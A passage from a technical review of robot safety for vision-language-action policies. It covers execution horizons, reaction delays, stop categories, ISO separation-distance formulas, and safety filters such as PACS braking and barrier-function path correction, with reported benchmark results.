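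Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, found a similar stall in a different setting. They tested π0.5 on two simulated benchmarks with moving objects and on three real tasks: placing an object in a moving cup, catching a rolling can, and picking a red cube from a conveyor belt. On the conveyor task, the policy did best with s = 5 after 1,000 fine-tuning steps, at 71%. After 5,000 steps it did best with s = 15, at 67%, because it barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. With a short s, the robot ran only this slow start and took images of a nearly unchanged scene, and the policy generated another slow start.

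In successful trials with the 5,000-step policy, the robot needed 61 inference calls and 15.1 seconds at s = 5, and 12 calls and 8.6 seconds at s = 15. Inference took about 145 ms and each action lasted 50 ms, so the worst-case delay in responding to anything new was about 400 ms at s = 5 and 900 ms at s = 15. The robot completed the task more often at s = 15, so an engineer who tuned s for task success would choose that setting. The success rate would not reflect the extra half second the robot could take to respond when a hand appears.

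The best prediction horizon, H, was more consistent and covered one second of motion on both simulated benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained separate policies for different values of H, and the best length was 25 actions on the benchmark that runs at 25 actions a second and 30 on the one that runs at 30. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan for an object that had already moved.

Short execution horizons helped more when the robot did not have to stop for inference. At s = 10 on the conveyor task, two synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of trials, while the asynchronous methods reached 60 to 75%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the pauses, when the cube keeps moving while the arm is still. The delay formula supports their explanation, with worst-case delays of about 790 ms for the synchronous robot and 650 ms for an asynchronous one, but that difference seems too small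 to triple the success rate by itself. Each of these results comes from only 15 to 20 trials, so the ranking among the asynchronous methods is uncertain.

Li and colleagues adapted the method from *FASTER*, which sends the first actions of a chunk before the rest are finished. On a static placement task, it delivered the first action about 100 ms after the request, compared with about 330 ms for RTC. On the conveyor, however, the two methods did equally well. The best results came from a method that fits a smooth curve through the end of the old motion and the start of the new one. Li and colleagues conclude that a fresh action is useful only if the arm can follow it without a jump.

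This agrees poorly with the results on everyday tasks in *REACT*, where trained RTC with a 10-action interval averaged 17.7%, far below π0.5 running full chunks. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since quick corrections help in picking a cube from a belt, while unscrewing a cap benefits from finishing a sequence. The implementations also differ, and Black, Ren and colleagues reported good results for the same technique with a different policy and tasks.

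Adaptive Action Chunking sets s from the policy's own output. It draws 20 candidate chunks, measures their entropy, which is high when the candidates differ widely, and cuts execution short where the entropy rises. In tests by Li and colleagues, it never beat the best fixed s, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts. Drawing 20 chunks also increased the wait for the first action from about 145 to 285 ms.

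They argue that entropy is the wrong trigger. The candidates disagree both in unfamiliar scenes and where the policy has several good options, and a new image doesn't resolve the disagreement in either case. A confident policy gives low entropy even just before the object moves away. In the kitchen scene, the network calculated its confidence from images that didn't show the hand, so the entropy would have been low and the robot would have carried out a long stretch of the swing.

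### What the fast update receives

Several recent designs avoid having to choose s by updating the motion within a chunk. A fast update helps the robot respond to a hazard only if the new information includes the hazard, and the designs differ in which information they refresh.

In VLA-Feedback, a slow planner, GR00T, produces a chunk of 16 actions but leaves out the last refinement step. A small module does that step for each action just before the robot executes it, using the latest camera image. This takes 2 ms because the planner has already computed and stored the rest. Ji and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks with moving targets, such as a toy that changed speed every two seconds, and average success rose from 27.5% with GR00T alone to 85.0%. On three real tasks, two of which had moving targets, it rose from 51% to 73%. Success on static simulated tasks stayed about the same.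 When they removed the image from the small module, success on the moving targets fell sharply, so the gain came from the fresh images.

A person's hand is a harder case than a moving toy. The module learned to imitate human demonstrations, so it can track targets that people tracked in them. It adjusts a nearly complete plan, and Ji and colleagues warn that one step may not be enough if the planner's chunk is far from a valid solution or the target changes abruptly near contact. Turning back from the dish rack is that kind of change. The estimated 12 ms is therefore the time until the hand can affect an action, though the action may still change very little.

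The same caution applies to the rolling buffer in the Reaction Game. When the hand appears, the next block to run has already had four of its five refinement steps, so only the last step uses the new images. Later blocks get more steps with them. A new block arrives every 333 ms, so a full change of plan may take several updates. The fastest version also encodes images in the background, and they were 233 ms old on average, and up to 416 ms old, when the network used them. Adding half of the 333 ms interval gives an average delay of about 400 ms. That is longer than the 267 ms calculated for running 10 of 50 actions, yet the measured key presses were 34 ms faster. Something other than image timing, perhaps the way each policy moved to the key, must account for the small differences at the bottom of that table.

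πR² refreshes something else. Park and Tulsiani (2026), in *πR²*, adapted a newer version of GR00T so that it acts on a fresh observation every 40 ms, about four times as often as before. They noticed that the robot's joint readings are far cheaper to process than images. On one graphics card, preparing and encoding the images took about 60 ms and four refinement steps took another 80 ms. Their version runs a single refinement step per call. It feeds that step the latest joint readings and a stored copy of the image features, while a background process prepares new features and replaces the copy when they are ready. During training, they delayed the image features by random amounts so that the policy would learn to work with old ones.

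The observation refreshed every 40 ms consists of joint positions and similar signals. These can show that the gripper has hit something or that an object is slipping, so the policy can correct its motion quickly. A hand that the arm has not touched enters the policy only through the background process, which takes at least the encoding time to detect it. Using 40 ms as the update time in the formula therefore gives the response time to a collision, not to an approaching person.

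### Whether a policy that looks in time also yields

A new image lets the policy change its plan, but the policy also needs to have learned to give way to people, and most training data contains none. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 10,563 recordings (164 hours) showing a two-armed robot working with a person in the scene. They trained π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 on some of its tasks and compared them with the same models trained on recordings made without a person.

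In two of the tasks, sorting waste and packing boxes, the robot and the person reached into the same space. Song and colleagues counted a conflict event whenever the person's arm entered the robot's workspace while the robot was acting, and counted the robot as yielding if it visibly retreated instead of colliding. π0.5 yielded in all 43 events during waste sorting and all 49 during box packing. GR00T N1.6 yielded in 89% of 47 sorting events and 95% of 63 packing events. The models trained without a person in the scene collided much more often.

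Both models executed only four actions from each chunk before the next inference call, so a longer execution horizon probably didn't cause GR00T's collisions. A difference in inference time could have contributed, but the models also differed in general skill, and GR00T succeeded less often on every task. Song and colleagues did not time the retreats, so the yield rates don't show how close the arms came or how a longer execution horizon would have changed the results. Four actions is a favourable setting, because even a policy that yields every time at s = 4 would have to finish a 50-action run before it could yield to a hand that appeared early in that run.

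The policy's behaviour depended heavily on what the operators had demonstrated. In an early version of waste sorting, the operators stopped the arms in place when the person approached, and the trained policy frequently collided. After Song and colleagues told the operators to pull the arms back, the policy learned to avoid the person. This avoidance also transferred to some conditions outside the training data. With two people taking turns at the table, π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 events. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurred in the recordings.

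## Protective stops beneath the policy

The robot's safety controller operates beneath the policy and the action queue. It halts the joints when someone presses a button, when a connected sensor detects a person, or when the arm exceeds a limit on speed or position. In the kitchen scene, this stop works the same way whether the queue holds one action or 49.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by when, or whether, the machine cuts power to its motors. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, and brakes and friction bring the machine to rest. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine, then cuts their power once it is still. A category 2 stop brakes the same way but leaves the power on, so the machine can hold its position and resume.

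A person who sees danger triggers an emergency stop, while the safety controller triggers a protective stop in response to a sensor or a breached limit. Franka Robotics' arms are common in tests of VLA policies. On its current arm, the emergency-stop input triggers a category 1 stop, according to the *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* (2026). Two more inputs accept other protective devices, and the installer chooses how the arm reacts to them. On Universal Robots arms, a fault in the safety system or a breached safety limit causes a category 0 stop, according to the company's *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*.

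The emergency-stop input is a poor choice for vetoes meant to cause little disruption. After an emergency stop, mechanical bolts lock the Franka arm's joints, and the arm sinks slightly as they engage. Franka Robotics warns that the arm may also lose its calibration or suffer damage. The company requires any device on that input to meet the standard for emergency-stop devices, which the output of a monitoring program does not. A category 2 stop, triggered through a configurable input, keeps the motors powered and makes restarting easier.

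Some laboratories may be running policies on the Franka Research 3 arm without its safe limits on position and speed in space. The Franka Control Interface lets an outside program drive the arm at 1 kHz, but on system software older than version 5.10 it cannot do so while those limits are configured, according to Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026). This restriction does not apply to the stop inputs.

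### The separation formula

A protective stop prevents a collision only if it starts early enough. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop before they touch it. In the simplest version, a light curtain (a row of beams around the workspace) stops the robot when a person crosses it. Other installations divide the floor into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a scheme in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red one.

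The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the protective separation distance, the shortest permissible distance between any moving part of the robot and any person:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h = v_h × (T_r + T_s) is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. If nothing measures the person's speed v_h, the specification sets it to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.
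- S_r = v_r × T_r is how far the robot moves towards the person, at speed v_r, before it starts braking.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far part of a body can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's.

The reaction time must include everything before the brakes engage. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) splits it into the delay in detecting the worker, which includes collecting and processing sensor data, and the time needed to activate the stop. This division is useful for vetoes because detection is usually slower.

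For fixed sensors such as light curtains, ISO 13855 uses a shorter formula, S = K × T + C, where T is the total stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives K as 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, and C as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 mm adds 128 mm, roughly how far a hand can pass between the beams before the curtain detects it.

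The published examples differ mainly in how fast the arm stops. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to Universal Robots' UR10e, with a reaction time of 4 ms and a stopping time of 100 ms. The person covers 166 mm in those 104 ms, and the robot moves 20 mm before braking and 50 mm while braking, for a total of 0.236 m before C and Z_d are added. For the smaller UR3, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) takes a stopping time of 400 ms from the user manual and arrives at about 0.8 m. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a reaction time of 0.1 s and a braking time of 0.43 s for an arm whose joints decelerate at no more than 1.5 rad/s², which gives 0.85 m for the person's movement alone.

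The UR10e result is too optimistic for general use. The example sets the arm's speed to 5 m/s, but an arm that slowed evenly from that speed over 100 ms would travel 250 mm, so the arm could meet the 50 mm limit only at lower speeds or with much harder braking. The example also enters 0.05 mm for Z_r, a value typical of repeatability, which measures how closely an arm returns to the same point. Franka Robotics quotes repeatability of less than 0.1 mm for its own arm, but a worst-case error of 50 mm for the position its safety functions rely on. The larger figure belongs in the formula.

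In its stopping data, Franka Robotics measures stopping time from the moment someone requests an emergency stop until the arm is still. This already includes the controller's reaction time, so an engineer who adds a separate allowance for it counts it twice. The appendix of the company's manual lists stopping times and distances for each joint, separately for category 1 and category 2 stops.

The separation formula does not include the prediction horizon H or the execution horizon s. A robot that has computed a second of motion needs the same distance as one that computes one action at a time, if both move at the same speed and stop equally fast. Chunk length affects the distance only when the veto has to pass through the policy, because the reaction time T_r then includes the wait for the next observation and the inference delay.

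A standing humanoid would fall if a safety system cut its power, so a learned balancing policy may have to bring it to rest. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that the stopping time then depends on that policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The researchers therefore measure the worst-case stopping time and use it to position the light curtain, but they do not claim a certified distance. They also limit the robot's commanded speed and route, because a humanoid can walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side.

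### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO/TS 15066 supplemented the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. A new edition of ISO 10218 appeared in February 2025, and its Part 2 now contains the specification's material, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. Part 2 covers three types of collaboration: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting, which allows contact below thresholds for pain and injury. According to The Robot Report, the additions to Part 1 include requirements for robots intended for collaborative use. Separation monitoring is therefore now part of the main standard, though Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard.

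The new edition also requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design. It creates a class of very weak robots with reduced control requirements. Existing arms have not caught up yet. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, updated in May 2026, gives January 2027 as the target for certification to the new Part 1. The July 2026 datasheet for the Franka arm still cites the 2011 edition and describes certification as ongoing.

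### Three routes for the same veto

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, and a monitor outside the policy decides that the arm must stop. The robot runs π0.5 under RTC with the same settings as before (20 ms per action and an inference delay of six actions). The veto could reach the joints in three ways:

- **Next observation.** The software passes the veto to the policy as a changed instruction, which the policy reads when it next takes images. In the worst case the new instruction takes effect after s + 6 actions, just as a new image would.
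- **Rewritten remainder.** The software starts computing new actions as soon as the veto arrives, and they take over after 120 ms. If the network is already working on a scheduled chunk and cannot abandon it, this can take up to 120 ms longer.
- **Stop input.** The monitor switches one of the arm's safety inputs, and the controller begins braking after 0.1 s, the reaction time in *Safe physical HRI*.

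Braking takes 0.4 s on every route, as on the UR3. This favors the two routes through the policy, since it assumes that the veto makes the policy brake as hard as the safety controller would. The table adds the three durations and multiplies the total by 1.6 m/s. It covers two monitors: a detector that needs 0.1 s to notice a person, and a semantic judge that needs 1.5 s.

| Route | Route delay | Total, 0.1 s detector | Person covers | Total, 1.5 s judge | Person covers |
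|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next observation, s = 44 | 1.00 s | 1.50 s | 2.40 m | 2.90 s | 4.64 m |
| Next observation, s = 25 | 0.62 s | 1.12 s | 1.79 m | 2.52 s | 4.03 m |
| Next observation, s = 6 | 0.24 s | 0.74 s | 1.18 m | 2.14 s | 3.42 m |
| Rewritten remainder | 0.12 s | 0.62 s | 0.99 m | 2.02 s | 3.23 m |
| Stop input | 0.10 s | 0.60 s | 0.96 m | 2.00 s | 3.20 m |

The algorithm of Black and colleagues permits an execution horizon of at most 44 at this delay. With the fast detector, raising the horizon from 6 to 44 doubles the total time, and the person comes 1.22 m closer before the arm stops. Using the stop input makes the total time independent of chunk length.

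With the semantic judge, the longer horizon adds the same 1.22 m, but this raises the total by only about a third. The person covers 2.4 m while the judge is deciding, so the total is 3.2 m even with the stop input. Making the judge twice as fast would remove 1.2 m, about as much as cutting s from 44 to 6. An engineer with a slow judge should therefore work on the judge first, unless the policy runs nearly its whole chunk and shortening the horizon would not reduce task success.

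The stop input is only 20 ms faster than rewriting the rest of the chunk, a difference of 3 cm at walking speed. This gap depends on the assumed reaction times. With the UR10e's 4 ms reaction time and the fast detector, the stop input needs 0.81 m, 19 cm less than rewriting. With a distant server and an inference delay of 16 actions, rewriting needs 1.31 m, while the stop input is unaffected. The stop input also works when the network connection has failed or the policy does not respond to the veto.

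The table includes only the person's movement. If the gripper is moving towards the person at 0.5 m/s, it travels 10 cm before it starts braking and another 10 cm while it brakes, even with the fast detector and the stop input. The separation distance becomes 1.16 m before adding C, Z_d and Z_r.

The kitchen doesn't have that much space. With the stop input and the fast detector, the separation distance must include 1.2 m for the movement of a hand reaching at 2 m/s alone, and a person clearing the same table may well be closer than that. If the arm could stop in 0.1 s, as in the earlier kitchen calculation, the hand's movement would still require 0.6 m. With a fixed separation distance, the robot would have to stand still whenever someone was at the table.

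A system that continuously measures the person's position can use a smaller distance. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that compute every position the robot and the person could reach in the next moments and let the robot keep working about 0.2 m from the person. Power and force limiting allows even smaller distances. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) expresses both rules as a limit on the robot's kinetic energy. Wherever a collision is possible, separation monitoring sets the limit to zero, and power and force limiting sets it to the threshold for pain or injury. A slow, light arm at a shared table can stay within the second limit without any veto of the policy's actions.

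### What a safety-rated stop responds to

All of these triggers are physical quantities. The Franka arm's safety functions check the positions of its flange, elbow, wrist and up to five user-placed spheres around the tool, as well as the speeds of the joints and of points on the arm. An external scanner can add distance to a person as another trigger. In the earlier example of an arm tipping bleach into a mug, all of these measurements could be normal, so no protective stop would occur. The manual lists handling liquids and use near children as misuse, so a home robot built on this arm would operate outside the conditions Franka Robotics designed it for.

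A semantic judge could recognise the bleach, and a relay could connect its output to one of the configurable inputs. From that input onwards, the stop is rated performance level d, Category 3, under ISO 13849-1. (This "Category" describes circuit redundancy and is unrelated to the stop categories.) Franka Robotics puts the probability of a dangerous failure at 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one in 21 million hours. That figure covers only the arm's own safety functions and excludes the chance that the judge mistakes the bottle for milk.

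The judge can therefore add to the stops the safety system already makes, but an engineer cannot use it to justify a shorter separation distance or to remove a light curtain. It also should not be able to clear a stop that a rated sensor has triggered. If the relay opens whenever the judge's program stops sending a regular signal, the arm halts when the program crashes. An overloaded judge that keeps sending the signal but answers late would go unnoticed unless the relay also checks the age of each answer.

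Stopping also leaves the arm where it is. If the gripper has pinned someone's wrist against the table, the halted joints keep it there. A stop that ends with the power off can make this worse, because the arm sinks a few centimetres as its locking bolts engage. According to the Franka manual, the installer must assess the risk of trapping a person. If someone is in mortal danger, the manual's emergency procedure is to press the emergency stop and then push or pull the arm away by hand, which overloads and damages the joints. In less urgent cases, someone can release individual joints with a special tool, but the part of the arm beyond an unlocked joint may then fall.

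A stop may not control the gripper either. Universal Robots states that its safety system neither protects nor monitors the tool on the end of the arm. The Franka arm has a safety function that cuts power to the tool, but it is rated lower than the others, at performance level b, and the gripper may drop whatever it is holding.

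## Braking along the path the chunk describes

A protective stop halts the joints without regard to the route the policy had planned. Römer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and Stanford, developed path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which brakes the arm along that route. PACS runs between the policy and the motors and changes the arm's speed along the chunk's path without changing the path.

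### From a chunk to a verified stop

Each action in the PACS setup is a small change in the joint angles. PACS adds these changes up, starting from the arm's measured position, to get a list of waypoints, then computes the fastest motion through all of them that stays within limits on each joint's speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). On the real arm, this took about 5 ms per chunk.

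A second loop, running at up to 1 kHz, decides how much of that motion the arm may carry out. It repeats these steps:

1. Read the latest positions of people and moving objects, and compute everywhere they could be in the next moments. This allows for their maximum speed and acceleration, measurement error and sensor delay.
2. Take the next short piece of the intended motion and add a stopping manoeuvre that stays on the path.
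3. Check whether the arm could meet a person or object at any point in this combined motion before it has stopped.
4. If it could not, execute the piece and keep the new stopping manoeuvre as the fallback. If it could, execute the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm begins in a safe position, so it always has a verified stop available. The guarantee holds only while people move no faster than the assumed limits, and it covers contact with a moving arm, not a person walking into an arm that has stopped.

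In the kitchen scene, suppose the position data are 0.1 s old and a hand can move at 2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s the arm needs 0.1 s to stop, and by then the hand could be anywhere within 40 cm of its last measured position. PACS brakes once that region reaches the stretch of path the arm needs for stopping. At 0.25 m/s the arm stops in 0.05 s and the radius shrinks to 30 cm, so a slower arm can work closer to the hand.

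The chunk gives the filter the path ahead. Earlier filters of this type accepted a single goal, which the arm had to reach at rest. With a chunking policy, such a filter must either stop at every waypoint or skip some. The kitchen arm's waypoints are 1 cm apart, and covering that distance from rest to rest takes 89 ms instead of the planned 20 ms if the arm accelerates and brakes at 5 m/s². When the filter has several waypoints, the arm can pass each one at speed, as long as enough path remains to brake on. Braking takes about three unexecuted actions from 0.5 m/s and five from 1 m/s.

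A long chunk therefore helps this filter. It doesn't delay the response to a hazard, because PACS measures positions itself at every step.

### Why the policy receives no velocity

The policies that Römer and colleagues ran on the real arm receive camera images and joint angles, but not joint speeds. In the demonstrations, an arm halfway to the dish rack is always moving at about the same speed. If the policy received speed too, and PACS had slowed the arm almost to a stop at that point, the input would combine a position and a speed that never occurred together in training. Without speed, the input is almost the same as in a demonstration at the same place on the path.

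The simulated policies had more information about speed, because they received the gripper's position at the last two timesteps, and the difference between the two shows how fast it was moving.

Leaving out speed also doesn't help when the task depends on timing. A path planned to meet a cube on a conveyor belt is wrong if the arm arrives a second late. Römer and colleagues limited this problem on hardware by taking new images after every six actions, or about 200 ms of planned motion. Each new chunk starts from the arm's measured position, so a slowed arm doesn't have to jump to catch up. Under real-time chunking, the filter would also have to pass the slowed motion back as the frozen prefix, as it would after a halt.

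### Results in simulation and on the arm

The simulated tests used three standard manipulation tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg), with a ball moving across the table in fixed patterns. The table gives the share of 100 rollouts in which the robot completed each task. PACS can enforce either separation monitoring or power and force limiting ("force limiting" in the table).

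| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, gripper-space controller | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS trajectory, braking switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Control barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Single actions, separation monitoring | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Single actions, force limiting | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, separation monitoring | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
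| PACS, force limiting | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Römer and colleagues attribute most of the drop from 0.91 to about 0.70 on the square-nut task to small errors in converting gripper targets into joint angles. The unfiltered policy avoided this conversion by using a controller that steers the gripper directly, while all the other methods required it. With braking switched off, the same joint-angle pipeline scored 0.70, so braking itself barely lowered the score.

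Treating actions one at a time did no harm on the lifting task, but success on the can task fell from 0.80 to 0.26 under separation monitoring. The effect seems to grow as the motion gets longer.

The researchers used a Franka arm to test three tasks close to a person. In sorting, the robot put red blocks in a box while the person took green ones, and no contact was allowed. In handover, it took blocks from a moving hand. In feeding, it put a fork into the cut-out mouth of a printed face and then withdrew it. They ran 30 trials per setting.

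| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |

With PACS, the share of time in violation was zero in every row. A violation means that the arm was moving too fast for the distance, not that it hit anyone. Because PACS enforces this same rule, the zeros confirm that the filter worked in real time, and the success rates are more informative. Over all 120 trials, average success was 0.80 with the filter and 0.79 without it. A sample of that size can't rule out a loss of several percentage points, but it rules out a collapse like the one with the barrier function.

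In the contact tasks, Römer and colleagues set energy limits of 0.265 J for a hand that can move away, 0.014 J for a hand that the arm could clamp against something, and 0.001 J for a fork near an eye. If the moving mass were 3 kg, those limits would correspond to speeds of 42, 10 and 2.6 cm/s.

### Filters that bend the path

A control barrier function gives each state a number h that measures how safe it is, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. A filter based on this function changes the policy's command as little as possible while limiting how quickly h can shrink. The arm can still approach an obstacle, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and the smallest change that satisfies the limit often moves the arm sideways.

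Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, a benchmark of 75 manipulation tasks, apply this idea to a whole chunk at once. They argue that filtering actions one at a time causes jitter, because each correction ignores the next. For a chunk of H actions u₀ to u_{H−1}, their filter solves:

minimise Σ ‖u_k − u_k^nom‖² + λ Σ ‖u_k − u_{k−1}‖² + ρ Σ ξ_k

subject to h(z_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(z_k) − ξ_k and ξ_k ≥ 0

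The first sum keeps the actions close to the policy's own, u^nom. The second, weighted by λ, penalises sudden changes between neighbouring actions. A model of the robot's motion predicts the state z_k, and h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. If γ is 0.2 and the arm is 10 cm outside the margin, one action may bring it no closer than 8 cm to it. The slack ξ_k lets the filter break that rule with a penalty set by ρ, so violations are strongly discouraged but still possible.

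Cui and colleagues offer one real-world case as evidence for the filter. A π0 policy had to move a blue bowl to a white plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The robot knocked the bottle over without the filter, but with the filter it went around the bottle and finished the task. They give no success rates for the filter, and the benchmark's main results are for policies running without it.

The filter also runs only when a new chunk arrives. In the kitchen, it would have finished half a second before the hand appeared and would not run again until the arm had completed the swing. To respond to a late veto, the robot would have to solve the problem again over the 25 remaining actions. The formula allows this, but Cui and colleagues did not test it.

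In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) join the chunk's waypoints into a trajectory. A barrier filter runs continuously at 150 Hz, following this trajectory and deviating from it only as far as the barrier requires. Their h is a smooth function, zero on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere, which they get by solving Poisson's equation over the free space around the robot. On the real arm, the system recomputed h 40 times a second from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The filter can therefore change the arm's motion partway through a chunk if a person steps in.

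They tested it with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that puts obstacles near the target or along the route. Across 1,600 episodes, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%, partly because collisions had been ending episodes. But on tasks that vary the target object, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some failures occurred when the filter had pushed the arm off course and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Others occurred when the arm was holding something and needed a longer detour than the policy could plan.

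*SafeLIBERO* results from different papers are hard to compare because Wilkinson and colleagues changed how they count collisions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% success when the barrier acts inside the policy's refinement steps. This outperformed a barrier applied to single actions, which matches the gap between chunks and single actions in the PACS tests.

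### When a detour beats a stop

An arm that can only brake along its path will stop short of a static obstacle, such as the bottle in front of the plate, and stay there until the policy happens to plan another route. A filter that bends the path is clearly better for static and nearly static obstacles, which Römer and colleagues leave to future work.

A person reaching for a cup usually withdraws within seconds, and waiting keeps the arm on a path like those the policy was trained on. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of trials and the barrier function in 43%. When the barrier function pushed the arm away from the person, the policy often failed to recover, and successful recoveries usually took a few seconds. Stopping was therefore no slower on average, with successful runs lasting 32.6 s under PACS and 35.8 s under the barrier function.

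It is less clear whether this was a fair test of barrier functions. All the hazards in the PACS tests were moving, which suits a method that waits. The policies were small networks trained on 200 demonstrations per task in simulation and 50 on hardware, so their training covered few unusual positions. Römer and colleagues tested PACS with both whole chunks and single actions, but reported only one form of the barrier function.

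*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) provides contrary evidence. Its filter protects the gripper, wrist and forearm by correcting each command separately, without following the chunk as a trajectory. In simulations with moving hazards, the share of π0.5 episodes with a collision fell from 65.62% to 27.27%, while task success barely changed (62.93% without the filter, 61.38% with it). So neither moving hazards nor action-by-action filtering is enough to explain an average of 0.04. However, the hazards moved at only 5 cm/s, which allows small corrections, and π0.5 was trained on far more varied data than the policies in the PACS tests.

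Detours still caused task failures in Agarwal's results. With stationary hazards, episodes that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.94% when the filter protected several parts of the arm. The PACS comparison is good evidence that braking preserves a narrowly trained policy, but only weak evidence against barrier functions in general. Testing PACS and a well-tuned barrier filter with the same π0.5 policy, on moving and fixed obstacles, would give stronger evidence.

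A detour can also be impossible. A fast-approaching obstacle may require the arm to move faster than its joints allow, and then no command satisfies the barrier. In that case, Agarwal's filter logs the problem and executes the policy's original command, even though it has just found that command unsafe. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes an emergency stop instead. A barrier filter used near people needs a stop to fall back on, and one that PACS had already verified would be a natural choice.

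### Checking a chunk before the controller gets it

MoveIt Pro, a commercial robot programming platform from PickNik, already includes a simpler check. Its ExecutePolicy component runs π0.5, SmolVLA and other chunking policies. According to PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior*, the component samples points along each chunk and checks them against the joints' position, speed and acceleration limits. It also checks whether the robot would collide with itself or with the planning scene, a geometric model of the surroundings. If any point fails, ExecutePolicy does not send the chunk to the controller.

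ExecutePolicy monitors the scene while the chunk runs and stops the robot if an object appears in the way. This is useful because PickNik's example commits 20 actions at 10 Hz, or two seconds of motion, from each chunk. The robot also stops if a force sensor reading exceeds a threshold, though by then it has already touched something.

The collision check adds 1 cm of padding around the robot's links by default, which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers in about 6 ms. PACS computes the region a person could reach next, but the documentation describes no equivalent for this check, so it suits obstacles that stay still or move slowly. The check also depends on the planning scene, and nothing checks for obstacles missing from that scene.

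Its joint, collision, force and continuity protections do not apply to a gripper on the standard gripper interface, so the policy can open it and drop whatever it is holding. If a chunk arrives late, the robot pauses and then resumes without warning, possibly acting on images that are several seconds old. PickNik warns users never to treat a pause as a safe moment to approach. A deliberate halt works better because it immediately cancels the arm and gripper commands and discards any chunk that arrives afterwards. The queue therefore cannot refill and restart the arm, as it could with the kitchen arm.

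### What a veto based on meaning would have to become

These filters all rely on geometry. PACS needs the positions of people and objects, with known limits on the measurement error and on how fast those people and objects can move. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter needs a map of occupied space and cannot avoid an obstacle that no sensor detects. A filter that used only geometry would also stop the robot from doing its job, because it would treat the object to be grasped as an obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore detect the target by name and clear it from the map, and MoveIt Pro's users must permit the intended contact before the run starts.

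A semantic judge that recognises bleach in the bottle has to supply something a filter can use. In Agarwal's system, which shows one way to do this, a vision-language model names the hazard at the start of an episode, a detector finds it in the images, and depth data turn it into an ellipsoid that the arm must not enter. On a laptop, naming takes about 1.1 s and detection another 0.5 s, but both run only once. After that, the filter needs about 2 ms per step, and a lightweight image tracker moves the ellipsoid along with the object. The system's weak point is its reliance on the right name. In six of 624 episodes, the model gave the same plausible but wrong phrase and the filter protected the wrong object.

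Safety rules can also be written more generally in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboGuard, a system in which a language model translates the rules into this form. In the survey's scheme, this reasoning runs about once a second, alongside a fast barrier filter.

For the bleach, a keep-out region around the mug would work if the judge's warning came before the bottle got there. If the arm is already pouring, the useful constraint is a limit on the bottle's angle, such as keeping it within 30 degrees of upright near the mug. An engineer would have to build that constraint into the filter in advance, since neither PACS nor the barrier filters above limit the angle of a held object.

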